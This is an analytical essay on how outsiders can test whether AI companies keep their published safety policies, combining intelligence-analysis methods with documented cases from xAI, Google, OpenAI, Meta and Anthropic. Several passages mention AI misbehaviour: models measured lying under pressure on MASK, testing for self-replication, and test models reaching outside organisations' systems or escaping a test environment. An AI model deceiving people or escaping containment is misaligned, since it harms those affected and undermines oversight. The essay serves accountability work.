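CSET added two more types. Instalment costs fall due over time, as when a company agrees to continuing verification of its systems. Reducible costs are paid early but may be recovered, as when a company invests in models whose workings are easier to interpret. Instalment costs are especially useful to outsiders because they give repeated chances to check on a company. For example, a company that has promised a risk report every few months has to keep finding staff to write it. One of CSET's case studies, on developers of large language models, counted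 Anthropic's decision to hold back its first Claude model until another company had released something comparable as a costly signal. CSET also warns that companies may assess costs differently from governments, and that some signals are unintentional.

A company's statements can be informative even though they are easy to make. Robert Trager showed why in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (2010). A threat can damage the whole relationship between two states, including on matters unrelated to the dispute. A state that cares little about the dispute therefore has a reason not to make the threat, so making it is some evidence that the state cares. Similarly, a chief executive who tells a regulator that the company will hold back its next model puts later dealings with that regulator at risk if the company releases the model anyway.

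Most of this theory grew out of the study of threats, whereas a safety policy is a reassurance. A state that will fight often loses little by saying so, but even a cautious company loses money when it delays a model, so it will try not to delay without good reason. The absence of expensive gestures is therefore only weak evidence about whether a company is sincere.

### Heuer's matrix

Analysts can use costly signals to decide which evidence to look for. Richards Heuer, a long-serving CIA officer, developed a method for evaluating that evidence. In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter of his 1999 book on the psychology of intelligence analysis, he observed that most analysts pick the answer they suspect is right and then check whether the facts support it. They usually find support, because most facts are consistent with several answers.

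Heuer's procedure has eight steps. The analyst first lists every reasonable hypothesis, preferably with help from colleagues who think differently, and then lists the evidence, including assumptions and any expected evidence that is missing. The third step is to make a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. The analyst works across each row, judging how well that item of evidence fits each hypothesis. In the fourth step, the analyst rewords the hypotheses where necessary and removes any evidence that fits them all equally well.

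The analyst then works down the columns, trying to reject hypotheses. Heuer thought the hypothesis with the least evidence against it was usually the most probable, and that the amount of evidence in its favour mattered much less. The last three steps are to check how far the conclusion depends on a few pieces of evidence that might be wrong, report how likely each hypothesis is, and name future events that would change the conclusion.

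Evidence is diagnostic if it helps distinguish between the hypotheses. A high temperature, in Heuer's example, shows a doctor that a patient is ill but hardly helps to identify the illness. Heuer also made up a matrix on whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. Saddam Hussein's public statement that he would not retaliate fitted every hypothesis, since he might say so whether or not he planned to attack. More frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents would be diagnostic, because they were more likely if Iraq was planning something. A company's statement that it takes its safety policy seriously is no more diagnostic than Saddam's, because sincere and insincere companies both make it.

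Heuer was particularly wary of the phrase "there is no evidence that". In 1998, American intelligence reported no indication that India would soon test nuclear weapons, and India then tested them. Heuer thought analysts should have asked whether they could realistically expect to see the preparations if India was hiding them. The same question applies to claims that there is no evidence a company misused a model internally, because if outsiders would see nothing whether or not misuse occurred, the lack of evidence is hardly a sign that none occurred.

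The procedure's greatest benefit may be that it leaves a record others can challenge. Heuer admitted that it doesn't guarantee a right answer, and American intelligence agencies have done little to measure whether such techniques make their judgements more accurate. Counting the items against each hypothesis gives only a rough ranking because some items matter far more than others. A strongly biased analyst can also fill in the cells to fit that bias, which may then look more objective than it would in an essay.

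### Four explanations of a company's conduct

Four explanations cover most of what outsiders suspect or hope about a company with a published safety policy.

| Explanation | What one would expect to see | What one would not expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| A: The policy governs decisions | Launches delayed or changed after bad test results; records dated before the decision; breaches that the company reports itself | Thresholds that move just as a model reaches them; safety staff who first hear of a launch from the news |
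| B: The company follows the policy when that is cheap and reads it narrowly when that is costly | Punctual reports and complete paperwork; new definitions, exceptions or late determinations when a launch is at stake | An expensive delay that a narrow reading would have avoided; an open breach where a narrow reading was available |
| C: The policy exists mainly for outside audiences | Polished documents timed for summits, hearings or fundraising; executives who rarely consult the policy; tests that finish after the launch decision | Budgets, training and records built around the policy; duties kept where no outsider would notice |
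| D: The policy is sincere but the organisation cannot carry it out | Missed deadlines on trivial duties as well as important ones; overstretched teams; frank admissions followed by repairs | Lapses that only ever help the company; the same failure after the staff and money to fix it have arrived |

Under Explanation B, a company resembles what Yarhi-Milo calls an opportunistic state. Such a state would like to change the balance of power but will not try when it thinks it could lose too much. An opportunistic company would like to be free of its policy and uses opportunities to get out of it as they arise, without ever planning to deceive anyone.

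The explanations differ most in what they predict about behavior that is hard to observe. Under A, a company keeps its promises even when outsiders can't check them, while under C it has little reason to. Internal records that come to light later, for example in a court case, are therefore the most useful evidence for an outsider comparing A with C.

B and D are also hard to separate, because a hurried team and an opportunistic one may both skip the same test before a launch. Checking duties that take almost no effort helps, because an opportunistic company would still fulfil them to look good, while a disorganised one would miss some.

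More than one explanation may be true of the same company. Its security team might follow the policy closely while its product managers treat it as publicity, and a new chief executive might change how the whole company treats it within a month. The company may not know its own intentions either. Jervis defined a state's intentions as how it thinks it will act in a wide range of future situations, and added that an actor may not know how it will act under given conditions. Executives who have never had to choose between their policy and a profitable launch may be wrong about which they would choose.

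### How far evidence should move a judgement

Heuer suggested an optional refinement to his matrix. Instead of a plus or minus, the analyst writes in each cell the probability of seeing that item if the hypothesis is true. Dividing one hypothesis's probability by another's gives a likelihood ratio, which measures how far the item should move us between them. The rule for using it comes from Bayes' theorem:

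posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are how much more likely we thought one explanation was than the other before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the same comparison after seeing it.

Suppose we want to know whether the policy of Harrow AI, the fictional company with the pathogen exam, governs its decisions (A) or exists mainly for outside audiences (C). We think the two are equally likely, so the prior odds are 1 to 1. Harrow then publishes its system card on time and later delays a profitable launch because a model has crossed a threshold. All the probabilities are invented.

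| Observation | Probability if A is true | Probability if C is true | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card published on time | 0.95 | 0.85 | about 1.1 |
| Profitable launch delayed on threshold grounds | 0.30 | 0.05 | 6 |

The system card raises the odds of A from 1:1 to about 1.1:1, or from 50% to 53%, because a company that wrote its policy for show would probably publish the card too. The delay multiplies the odds by six, to about 6.7:1, or 87%. A delay is unlikely even under A, since most launches don't cross a threshold, but it is strong evidence because it is much less likely under C.

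We learn little if Harrow launches without a delay, because the model may not have reached any threshold. With the same numbers, the ratio is 0.70 to 0.95, or about 0.74, which lowers the probability of A from 50% to only 42%. A launch would be much stronger evidence against A if we knew that the model had crossed the threshold and that the filters weren't ready. With a probability of 0.05 under A and 0.80 under C, such a launch would lower the probability of A from 50% to about 6%.

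The figure of 87% holds only if A and C are the only possibilities. Suppose instead that all four explanations start at 25%. If the on-time system card has a probability of 0.95 under B and 0.60 under D, and the delay has a probability of 0.05 under B and 0.10 under D, then the probability of A after both observations is about 66%. A is still well ahead of the others, but leaving out B and D would make us far too confident in it.

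Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the items are independent under each explanation, meaning that once we assume the explanation is true, seeing one item doesn't change the probability of the next. Suppose three newspapers report Harrow's delay. If we treat the reports as three separate delays, we multiply by six three times and get odds of 216 to 1, or more than 99%. But if all three reporters relied on the same announcement by Harrow, the second and third articles add no further evidence, and the ratio is still 6. For each new item, the analyst should ask how probable it is under each explanation, given the items already counted.

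Outsiders usually see only a company's claim that it delayed a launch because of a safety threshold. A company whose model was late for another reason, such as a chip shortage, might make the same claim. If we raise the probability of such a claim under C from 0.05 to 0.20, the ratio falls from 6 to 1.5, and the final probability of A falls from 87% to 63%. This is the check in Heuer's sixth step, and it shows that most of the confidence in A came from one number. An investigator should therefore focus on finding out whether the model was otherwise ready to ship.

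A company could keep every promise in its policy for three years without showing whether it would keep one that conflicted with its interests, if none of them ever did. It would take about sixteen on-time system cards to provide as much evidence as one delay that hurt the company's interests, even if each card were independent of the last. They aren't independent, because a company that has a template and a team for the first card can produce the second with much less effort. No number of cards can distinguish a company that always follows its policy from one that follows it only when that is easy, because both would publish easy documents equally reliably, giving a likelihood ratio of 1 for every card.

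### Indicators fixed in advance

Invented probabilities are easy to adjust after the fact, so analysts try to write down beforehand what they will look for. The U.S. Army Intelligence Center defines indicators as observable actions that confirm or deny an enemy's capabilities and intentions. Pherson Associates (2012), a firm that trains analysts, defines them more strictly as a set of observable conditions or events that would be very unlikely to occur together unless the thing in question were true.

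Warning signs matter more when they appear together. A single missed deadline has many possible causes, but it would be much harder to explain as an accident if the company also reworded a threshold that week and the person responsible for the tests left.

An outsider preparing for Harrow's next launch might write a list like this and put a date on it:

- Harrow publishes the model's exam score on or before the day of release.
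- The outside laboratory confirms that it received the finished model, and that it sent its results before Harrow decided to launch.
- If the score is above 95, nobody outside Harrow can use the model until the filters are working.
- The threshold of 95 does not change between the start of testing and the launch.

The list should also include what each outcome would mean for each of the four explanations, and what the outsider will conclude if the laboratory refuses to comment. Heuer advised doing this early because people who have said what would change their minds find it harder to explain away such an event when it happens.

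Companies can also read such lists, and may take more care over the listed items than over the rest. This makes indicators that are easy to satisfy unreliable, but does much less harm to those that require a large sacrifice. For example, Harrow would still have delayed a launch by two months even if it did so only to impress its critics.

### Grading the source and the report

Much of the evidence about AI companies comes from people with something to gain or lose, including the companies. Armies and intelligence agencies deal with this by giving every report two grades, one for the reliability of the source and one for the credibility of the information. NATO requires its members to judge the two separately. The standard matrix, included in the US Army's field manual *Human Intelligence Collector Operations*, runs from A (a history of complete reliability) to F (no basis for judging) for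 the source, and from 1 (confirmed by independent sources) to 6 (not yet possible to judge whether it is true) for the information.

The two grades often differ. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008) points out that an excellent source can knowingly pass on third- or fourth-hand information, and that a source with a poor record sometimes has critical information. It recommends finishing the check on the information before reconsidering its source. But when the US Army tested an earlier version of the scale, only about a quarter of the subjects treated the two grades as independent.

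Suppose a respected engineer at Harrow says she has heard that another team skipped the pathogen exam. She might get a B for reliability, but her report should get a 3 or worse until someone closer to the exam supports it. An anonymous account then posts a test log. The account gets an F because nobody knows who runs it, but the log might get a 2 because its dates match those in a document Harrow has already published.

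The Defense Intelligence Agency gives analysts questions to ask about a human source: what the person could have seen from their position, what their motives are, how accurate their earlier reports were, and whether anyone who passed the report on added their own opinions. The same questions should be asked about a company's statements about itself. The company has better access to the facts than anyone else but also the strongest motive to make itself look good, so its admissions of failure usually deserve a higher grade than its claims of success.

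The agency also warns about circular reporting, in which one piece of information reaches an analyst by several routes and looks like confirmation, as with the three newspapers. The analyst should trace each report to the person who first saw the event before counting it as separate evidence.

American intelligence agencies adopted formal standards of this kind after a faulty 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons. In *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, Gerald McMahon (2024) recounts how Congress responded to the estimate with a law on the integrity of analysis. Under the resulting directive, analysts should describe how credible their sources are, separate information from assumptions, and consider alternative explanations. McMahon examines whether AI tools can meet those standards when they help write intelligence reports, but an outsider writing about an AI company could adopt them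 almost unchanged.

### Where companies differ from states

The methods for weighing evidence carry over to AI companies better than the methods for collecting it. Outsiders have no spies or intercepts, and a journalist who broke into a company's computers would be committing a crime. But unlike an enemy power, a company shares many interests with the people watching it, some of whom are its customers, and it will often answer their questions.

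A company that misleads investors or customers about its safety practices may face a lawsuit, whereas no court could have penalized the Soviet Union for breaking its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. The threat of a lawsuit makes a definite promise more credible, but it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep such promises out of the policy.

AI companies also often lose staff to rivals. Vladimir Pasechnik had to defect to tell anyone about the Soviet biological weapons programme, whereas an AI researcher can change employers and stay in the same city. A secret known to hundreds of mobile employees should be harder to keep than one inside a Soviet ministry, so silence from former staff is slightly stronger evidence that a company is following its policy. It is still weak evidence if those staff have signed confidentiality agreements or own shares in the company.

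States usually hide changes to their war plans, and analysts of China's policy once argued over a single promise missing from a white paper. AI companies often publish their revised policies with a list of changes, which makes the revisions easier to study. But the ability to revise a policy also weakens the promises in it. A company can untie its own hands, in Fearon's terms, by loosening a rule shortly before it would become a burden and then complying with the new version. Whether the company faces consequences depends on how many people notice and care.

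The most troublesome difference is that companies set their own thresholds and score themselves against them. China decides for itself what it would count as a first use of nuclear weapons, but other countries can check whether a missile has landed. Harrow writes, runs and marks its own pathogen exam, and decides what the mark means. If its staff make only a half-hearted effort to draw out what the model can do, the score will be low and Harrow will still have complied with every word of its policy. The statement "the model did not reach the threshold" is therefore a claim by an interested party and needs a grade like any other claim. An outsider can't take it as a fact in the way that an arms inspector takes a count of missiles.

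Outsiders get many more chances to check an AI company's policy than they had to check the Soviet nuclear promise, which no crisis ever tested. The leading AI companies release new models several times a year, and each release could show whether the company follows its policy when doing so is inconvenient. Evidence that took decades to accumulate about a state may take a year or two to accumulate about a company, though it also goes out of date faster as the staff and the policy change.

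### The danger of false accusations

Methods designed for monitoring enemies may make people more likely to see those they monitor as enemies. According to Snyder, the common errors Jervis described include overestimating how much opponents intend the harm they cause and underestimating how much those opponents are reacting to one's own actions. Yarhi-Milo adds that observers who already distrust an adversary tend to discount even reassurances that require real sacrifice, dismissing them as tricks or attributing them to economic or domestic motives.

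Critics of AI companies can easily make accusations that no observation could disprove. They can say that a company put profit first if it launches on schedule, and that it wanted publicity or had an unfinished product if it delays. Such accusations can ruin a reputation without any evidence. They can also make safety policies worse, because a company that gets more criticism for breaking a precise promise than for making a vague one will learn to be vague. A company with no policy will avoid having its conduct checked against one.

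The risk is real, and analysts can reduce it by giving explanations A and D the same care as B and C, which takes more than a change of tone. Before deciding what the evidence means, the analyst writes down what an honest company and a merely disorganised one would have done. Each of the four explanations also has to make some observation unlikely. A critic who considers a costly delay equally likely under C and A, for example, can't use it to test C against A.

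We need the most discipline when we suspect deception. Heuer warned analysts not to reject the idea of deception merely because they had seen no sign of it, since good deception leaves few signs. Team B made the opposite error, treating the lack of evidence for a Soviet weapon as a hint that the weapon existed. We can avoid both errors by using the likelihood ratio. If a company is hiding something competently, we might have a 95% chance of finding no trace of it. If it is hiding nothing, the chance is close to 100%. Finding no trace should therefore make us slightly less suspicious, never more, but it isn't enough to clear the company.

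Explanation D needs particular attention because accusers tend to leave it out. Suppose Harrow can't produce the log of a test it says it ran before an important launch. The test may have gone badly or never taken place, or someone may have failed to save the file. An investigator can look into this by asking for the logs of minor models that nobody worried about. If half of those are missing too, poor record-keeping becomes much more likely. If only the important log is missing, there is more reason to suspect that the test went badly or never happened. If the policy requires Harrow to keep the log, Harrow has breached it in either case, and the model's users are no safer if the breach was accidental.

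## Where have companies' actions departed from their published policies?

To show that a company broke its safety policy, a critic needs to cite the clause, the act that conflicts with it, and the date of each, and include the company's reply. In most of the documented gaps, a company exceeded a threshold, read the scope of a duty narrowly, failed to publish a document, or missed a deadline. A critic can prove that a company exceeded a threshold with two published numbers, but a dispute about scope often depends on tests that only the company has seen.

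Some of the broken promises were pledges to governments that were never in a company's own policy. These were mainly the commitments that the White House obtained in 2023 and those that companies signed in Seoul in 2024. A company can fall short of such a pledge while fully following its own policy.

### xAI's limit on dishonesty

In its Risk Management Framework of 20 August 2025, xAI (2025) made a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK a condition for deploying a model. MASK uses about 1,000 questions to test whether a model contradicts its own beliefs when pressured to lie. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated six days after the framework, reports a rate of 71.9% for a coding model that customers could already use. Chance can't explain a result 22 percentage points over the limit, because the standard error on a test of that length is about 1.6 points.

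xAI gave its reasons in the card. It intended the model for coding and didn't expect many people to use it as a general assistant, so it concluded that the results "do not currently pose serious concerns". It also judged the overall risk low because the model was weaker than Grok 4 at tasks that could help someone make weapons or hack computers. But the card doesn't mention the 50% limit, which has no exception for coding models, and xAI acknowledged in the same card that customers could use the model for general chat.

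xAI had a better defence available than the one it gave. Its framework allows that, for a particular type of release, the expected benefits may outweigh the risks identified by one benchmark. The example it gives is a model with dangerous hacking skills that goes only to trusted parties, which is not much like a coding model on general sale. Still, xAI could have argued the point, and in the card it didn't try.

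Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the watchdog AI Lab Watch, pointed out the violation at the end of *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* and noted that xAI had not directly acknowledged it. The Information reported it in the week that California's governor signed a law requiring the largest AI companies to follow their own safety policies, and quoted Stein-Perlman as saying that xAI was trying to break its policy "quietly". The violation is about as well established as outsiders can make it, because xAI published both the limit and the result. But the fact that xAI published the result weakens the claim that it acted quietly.

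The xAI case also helps to distinguish between the four explanations of a company's conduct. A company that reads its policy narrowly when compliance is burdensome (Explanation B) would probably have invoked the exception. xAI mentioned neither the exception nor the limit, which is more likely if the people releasing the model weren't consulting the policy. They might have regarded it as a document for outsiders (C), or the company might have been too disorganised to apply a rule it had written a week earlier (D).

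The breach may have added little danger. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. If so, a model that passed might have been no safer.

xAI's next relevant result was very close to the limit. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, writes that Grok 4.1 Thinking had an "honesty rate of 49%", just below the threshold. She works for the Midas Project, an advocacy group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and alleged violations of them. She seems to have meant *dishonesty*, since LLM Stats' *MASK* lists the model at 0.510, which fits 49% dishonest answers. On that reading xAI complied, but by less than one standard error, so a second run could easily have put the model over the limit. xAI (2025) restated the limit in December, four months after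 exceeding it. The framework that xAI (2026) brought into force in June has no numerical threshold at all.

xAI's other numerical limit was harder to check. Under the 2025 frameworks, a model could answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry from an internal benchmark. AI Lab Watch reported in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* that xAI's model did not refuse direct requests about synthesising sarin, a nerve agent, though it allowed that xAI might have chosen narrow safeguards deliberately. Answers about one chemical can't establish that the rate on the benchmark was above 5%, and outsiders don't have the questions.

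### Google's Deep Think update

Deep Think is a mode in which Google's Gemini models spend longer on hard problems before answering. Google released an upgraded version on 12 February 2026, and TestingCatalog (2026) reported that Google AI Ultra subscribers could use it immediately.

In version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), which was then in force, Google DeepMind commits to assessing the risks of a new frontier model when it first deploys the model externally. It also commits to a further assessment if a later version has "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", but it doesn't have to repeat steps if the previous assessment is still appropriate.

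Gallagher alleges that Google evaded this clause. The updated Deep Think scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that that model's evaluations applied. When pressed further, the spokesperson said Google had run extra safety tests and that these supported the launch. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out seven days after the Deep Think update. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Google said the "upgraded core intelligence" behind the new model had first appeared in Deep Think the week before. Gallagher infers that for seven days people were using an unannounced frontier model while Google pointed to the evaluation of its predecessor.

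Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes the model as based on Gemini 3 Pro, so the spokesperson's first answer may have been imprecise rather than false. The card also reports a full evaluation under the framework, "focusing on Deep Think mode", which found that the model had not reached any of Google's critical capability levels (its name for capability thresholds). The evaluation was complete within a week of the Deep Think launch. Seven days seems short for a full evaluation in five areas of risk, so Google may well have done some or all of it before the launch.

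Results in the same card strongly suggest that a new assessment was due. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, the new model in Deep Think mode averaged 1.27 times the human baseline, compared with 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. It cut the running time of one training script from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human reference solution. Its hacking ability had also increased, though not to the critical level. These results are better evidence of a material increase than the ARC-AGI-2 scores, which compare Deep Think with a model not using that mode.

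The main question is when Google finished its assessment, and the card gives no dates for the tests. If Google finished before 12 February, it followed its policy but gave the Midas Project an incomplete answer. If it finished afterwards, critics could reasonably call that a breach, although the framework allows assessments both before and after deployment and sets no express deadline for updated models. The published evidence supports criticism of Google's answers to the Midas Project more strongly than it supports a claim that Google broke its policy. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* reports that version 3.1 of the framework, issued in April 2026, introduced a named step for deciding whether a new version of a model has gained materially in capability.

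Other companies have made similar arguments about scope. OpenAI did not publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 in 2025, saying it was "not a frontier model". In February 2026, OpenAI and its critics disagreed about which safeguards the company's cybersecurity threshold required for GPT-5.3-Codex.

A less well-supported allegation concerns Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to outside partners in 2026. An AI-generated article credited to Smith and a research desk summarises a LessWrong post arguing that Anthropic omitted a discussion required by version 3.0 of its policy. The requirement applies when Anthropic "publicly deploy[s]" a model that it determines is significantly more capable than those in its latest Risk Report. An obvious defence is that a release to selected partners isn't public. The article is a weak source because it is AI-generated and second-hand, so an investigator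 should check the system card before drawing a conclusion.

### Documents that arrived late or never

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card. On 3 April, Google's head of product for Gemini explained that the company regarded the release as "experimental", according to the timeline in PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*. But anyone could use the model for free, and Google was advertising it as its most capable.

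*Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) describes how Google released a model without a such a report, despite two earlier promises. At the White House in 2023, Google agreed to publish reports on major public releases more powerful than the existing state of the art, including the safety evaluations it had carried out. In Seoul, it promised to be publicly transparent about how it implemented such evaluations, with exceptions for sensitive information. Google said that it had tested the model before release and that a report was coming. It published a six-page model card three weeks after the launch and a longer report in late June.

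Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate". In August, 60 British lawmakers signed a letter from PauseAI, which campaigns against rapid AI development, accusing the company of a breach of trust. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Google responded that it was meeting its public commitments and that testers including the UK's AI Security Institute had examined the model.

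Google clearly published the card late, but the pledges Nolan and Kahn quote don't set a number of days for publication. The lawmakers seem to have noticed this gap, because they asked Google to define deployment as the moment the public gains access and to publish its reports on a fixed timetable. The delay also didn't clearly breach Google DeepMind's own framework, in which Stelling and colleagues found no commitment to publish evaluation results. We also can't infer much from a late card about whether Google did the tests on time.

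OpenAI also published the system card for its Deep Research tool weeks after releasing it. xAI had signed the Seoul commitments too, but Fortune (2025) reported that it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August.

In Seoul, companies had also promised to produce safety policies by 10 February 2025. The Midas Project (2025) checked the sixteen original signatories nine days after the deadline and found that most had not met every part of the promise, including Mistral AI, Meta and xAI. This test is demanding, and it groups companies with incomplete policies together with those that had none. xAI had published a draft made up largely of placeholders, which it didn't replace until August. METR later found that four of the sixteen, including Mistral AI, still had no framework. Those four cases are the simplest to judge because there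 is no policy text to interpret.

Meta had published a policy, and the better-documented complaint against the company concerns its White House commitments. Signatories agreed to give "significant attention" to testing for several dangers, including models that can copy themselves. In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, Stein-Perlman said that Meta and Microsoft did not appear to test for this. Meta replied that it didn't test specifically for self-replication but did test whether its models could carry out cyberattacks autonomously, which one could regard as a precursor. Meta thus confirmed the claim about its own testing, but it remains unclear whether testing for a precursor counts as significant attention.

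### Anthropic's three days

Anthropic itself disclosed the clearest example of a missed deadline. When it announced the second version of its policy in October 2024, it also reported that its first review of how well it had followed the original had found a small number of shortfalls. In one, it completed a set of evaluations three days late. In another, it was unclear about how and where to record changes to its placeholder evaluations.

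Anthropic's account needs little corroboration because it admits a failure, but it is weak evidence about the rest of the company's conduct. A company that wanted to look scrupulous might report a three-day delay just as an honest one would, since the admission does it almost no harm. Anthropic also did the review itself and chose which examples to describe. A self-reported failure that had embarrassed the company or delayed a launch would be much stronger evidence.

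### Accidents and breaches

In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that models it was testing had reached the systems of outside organisations. Such an incident can be serious without breaching policy, because a company can follow its policy fully and still overlook a flaw in a test environment.

To show that Anthropic breached its policy, a critic would have to identify something it promised and didn't do, such as isolating its tests in a particular way. If no clause covers the matter, the incident is evidence about whether the policy is adequate, and perhaps a sign that it needs one. Either way, the organisations whose systems the models reached may have a grievance.

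A company can also breach its policy after an accident. If a model got out of its test environment, Anthropic might make the determination that starts its 30-day deadline for publishing a risk analysis. Publishing nothing by that deadline would then be a breach. xAI's release of Grok Code Fast 1, by contrast, was a breach that involved no known accident.

### When companies did what they had promised

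In 2025, Anthropic's policy required stronger safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for models that might substantially help people make biological or similar weapons. That May, the company activated them when it released Claude Opus 4, which it thought might be that capable. It added classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous answers, and tightened security around the model's weights. AI Lab Watch, usually a harsh critic, considered Anthropic's published evidence that the classifiers worked "decent", though short of a full safety case.

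Outsiders could tell the classifiers were running because they sometimes blocked harmless requests. One reader of AI Lab Watch's article described asking Claude Opus how a fictional galactic empire might control its frontier planets. The model stopped mid-sentence while discussing biological monitoring, and the reader guessed that the setting's genetically engineered characters had triggered the filter. Such interruptions annoy paying customers, so a company that only wanted to appear to have a safeguard would have a reason to make its filters less sensitive. The classifiers are therefore moderately good evidence that the policy was affecting the product.

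The security half of ASL-3 is less convincing. Shortly before the standard applied, Anthropic changed it so that it no longer required protection against some insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. AI Lab Watch presumes that the company couldn't meet the original version, which is an inference from the timing. Anthropic dates version 2.2 of the policy to 14 May, the same month it activated ASL-3. Within a few weeks, then, Anthropic's actions provided evidence for both Explanation A, because it accepted a burden its policy imposed, and Explanation B, because it narrowed a requirement just before it took effect.

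OpenAI and Google DeepMind took similar steps that summer. In July, OpenAI added safeguards against biological misuse to ChatGPT Agent and published an outline of how they worked. In August, Google DeepMind released an earlier version of Deep Think, based on Gemini 2.5, with a model card. The Decoder said the card detailed a comprehensive review under the company's safety framework. Google DeepMind also said it had implemented the framework's recommended level of security. AI Lab Watch found that claim entirely credible but thought the recommended level was too low.

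### Scoring the White House commitments

All of these cases came to light because someone was looking for a failure or a company chose to publicise a success. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is more systematic, checking every signatory against the same list.

The White House had obtained eight commitments from sixteen companies, most of which made them in 2023. Wang and colleagues divided these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on their wording. They then looked for documents each company had published by the end of 2024 showing it had done what each indicator described. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest. A company got a point for an indicator if its documents were sufficient evidence, and no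 point if they weren't or if the team found none.

| Commitment | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Microsoft | Meta | Average of all 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and provenance | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Public reporting | 71% | 100% | 86% | 71% | 71% | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 75% | 50% | 100% | 75% | 75% | 55% |
| Information sharing | 100% | 100% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 53% |
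| Adversarial testing (red-teaming) | 100% | 100% | 67% | 33% | 67% | 35% |
| Addressing society's greatest challenges | 67% | 0% | 67% | 67% | 67% | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% | 50% | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 67% | 67% | 33% | 67% | 0% | 23% |
| All 30 indicators | 83% | 80% | 77% | 73% | 67% | 53% |

Amazon and Meta both scored 67%. In the study's table of individual scores, IBM scored 53%, Nvidia and Salesforce 50%, Palantir 47%, Cohere 43% and Scale AI 40%. Adobe, Inflection and Stability AI each scored 37%, and Apple, which signed at least ten months after the others, scored 13%.

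The abstract gives an average of 17% for weight security, but the scores in the detailed table average 23%. The table gives Palantir all three points for weight security, and the average falls to 17% if it gets none. Most companies received full marks for watermarking audio and images, but several of them don't make models that produce either, so their high scores mean little. The eight companies that do make such models averaged 84%.

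The average of 53% reflects what Wang and colleagues found in companies' own documents, so the other 47% can't be read as broken promises. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, so a company could have had excellent security, kept the details private for good reason, and scored zero. Scores could also be too high, because the study left out leaks, journalism and outside analysis. A company that described a practice it didn't follow would still have earned the point. Companies also got credit for positive steps even where their other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta got its point for protecting children through partnerships with child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

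Vague commitments made the scoring harder still. OpenAI received full marks for rewarding people who report flaws, but Transformer had reported in 2024 that OpenAI's bug bounty excluded problems with its models. OpenAI may have changed the programme in the meantime, or the two assessments may have applied different standards. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that they have been fulfilled.

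### Why the known gaps don't give a rate

A list of known violations is not enough to calculate how often companies break their safety policies. The calculation also depends on how many times a policy required a company to do something, and outsiders can't count many of those occasions because they arise inside the company.

The list also penalises companies that publish more. Suppose Harrow AI and a competitor each had 40 duties under their policies last year, and each failed to carry out four. Harrow publishes enough for outsiders to check 30 of its duties, and the competitor enough to check five. If the failures are spread evenly, outsiders should expect to find three at Harrow and one or none at the competitor, so Harrow would look several times worse for the same conduct.

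Publicity also distorts the count. Watchdogs spend most of their time on a few famous companies, and companies seldom make the news for meeting a commitment on time. AI Lab Watch, The Information and the Midas Project all wrote about the same breach involving Grok Code Fast 1, which they had identified from the same two xAI documents. A simple total would also give Anthropic's three-day delay the same weight as the release of a model that was 22 points over a limit.

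Differences in wording make comparisons between companies even less reliable. Critics could identify xAI's departure from its policy because the company had set a numerical limit and then published a MASK score above it. A model with the same score would not exceed any numerical limit in xAI's June 2026 framework.

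## What does it show when a company rewrites its policy or keeps two of them?

xAI broke no rule when it left its numerical limit on dishonesty out of its June 2026 framework. An outsider who only compares conduct with the rules in force will miss such a change, but the revision is itself evidence of how the company treats its policy. An outsider can look at when the company made it, whether it loosened or tightened the rules, how much notice it gave, and whether it behaves as though its stated reasons were true.

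The timing of a change is informative when the rule is about to restrict the company. If the fictional Harrow AI raises the limit on its pathogen exam from 95 to 98 just after a model scores 96, it can launch a model that the old rule would have blocked, whereas the same change would gain it nothing for now if its best model scored 40. The direction of a series of changes matters more than that of any single change, because a company that learns from experience should sometimes discover that its rules were too weak. Announcing a change in advance gives employees and critics a chance to object while the company can still change its mind. Readers can also test a company's stated reasons by checking whether its other positions fit them. For example, a company that says it dropped a rule because its rivals ignore it ought to want a law that binds everyone.

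Anthropic's October 2024 revision shows how hard it can be to interpret a policy change. The company had found four ways it had fallen short of its original policy, including the evaluations it finished three days late. It dealt with three of them by changing the policy. It extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, cleared up an ambiguity about replacing placeholder tests, and dropped a safety buffer that its tests couldn't measure. It changed its practice only in the fourth case, where testers had left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Each policy change had a plausible technical reason but also meant that the same conduct would comply next time.

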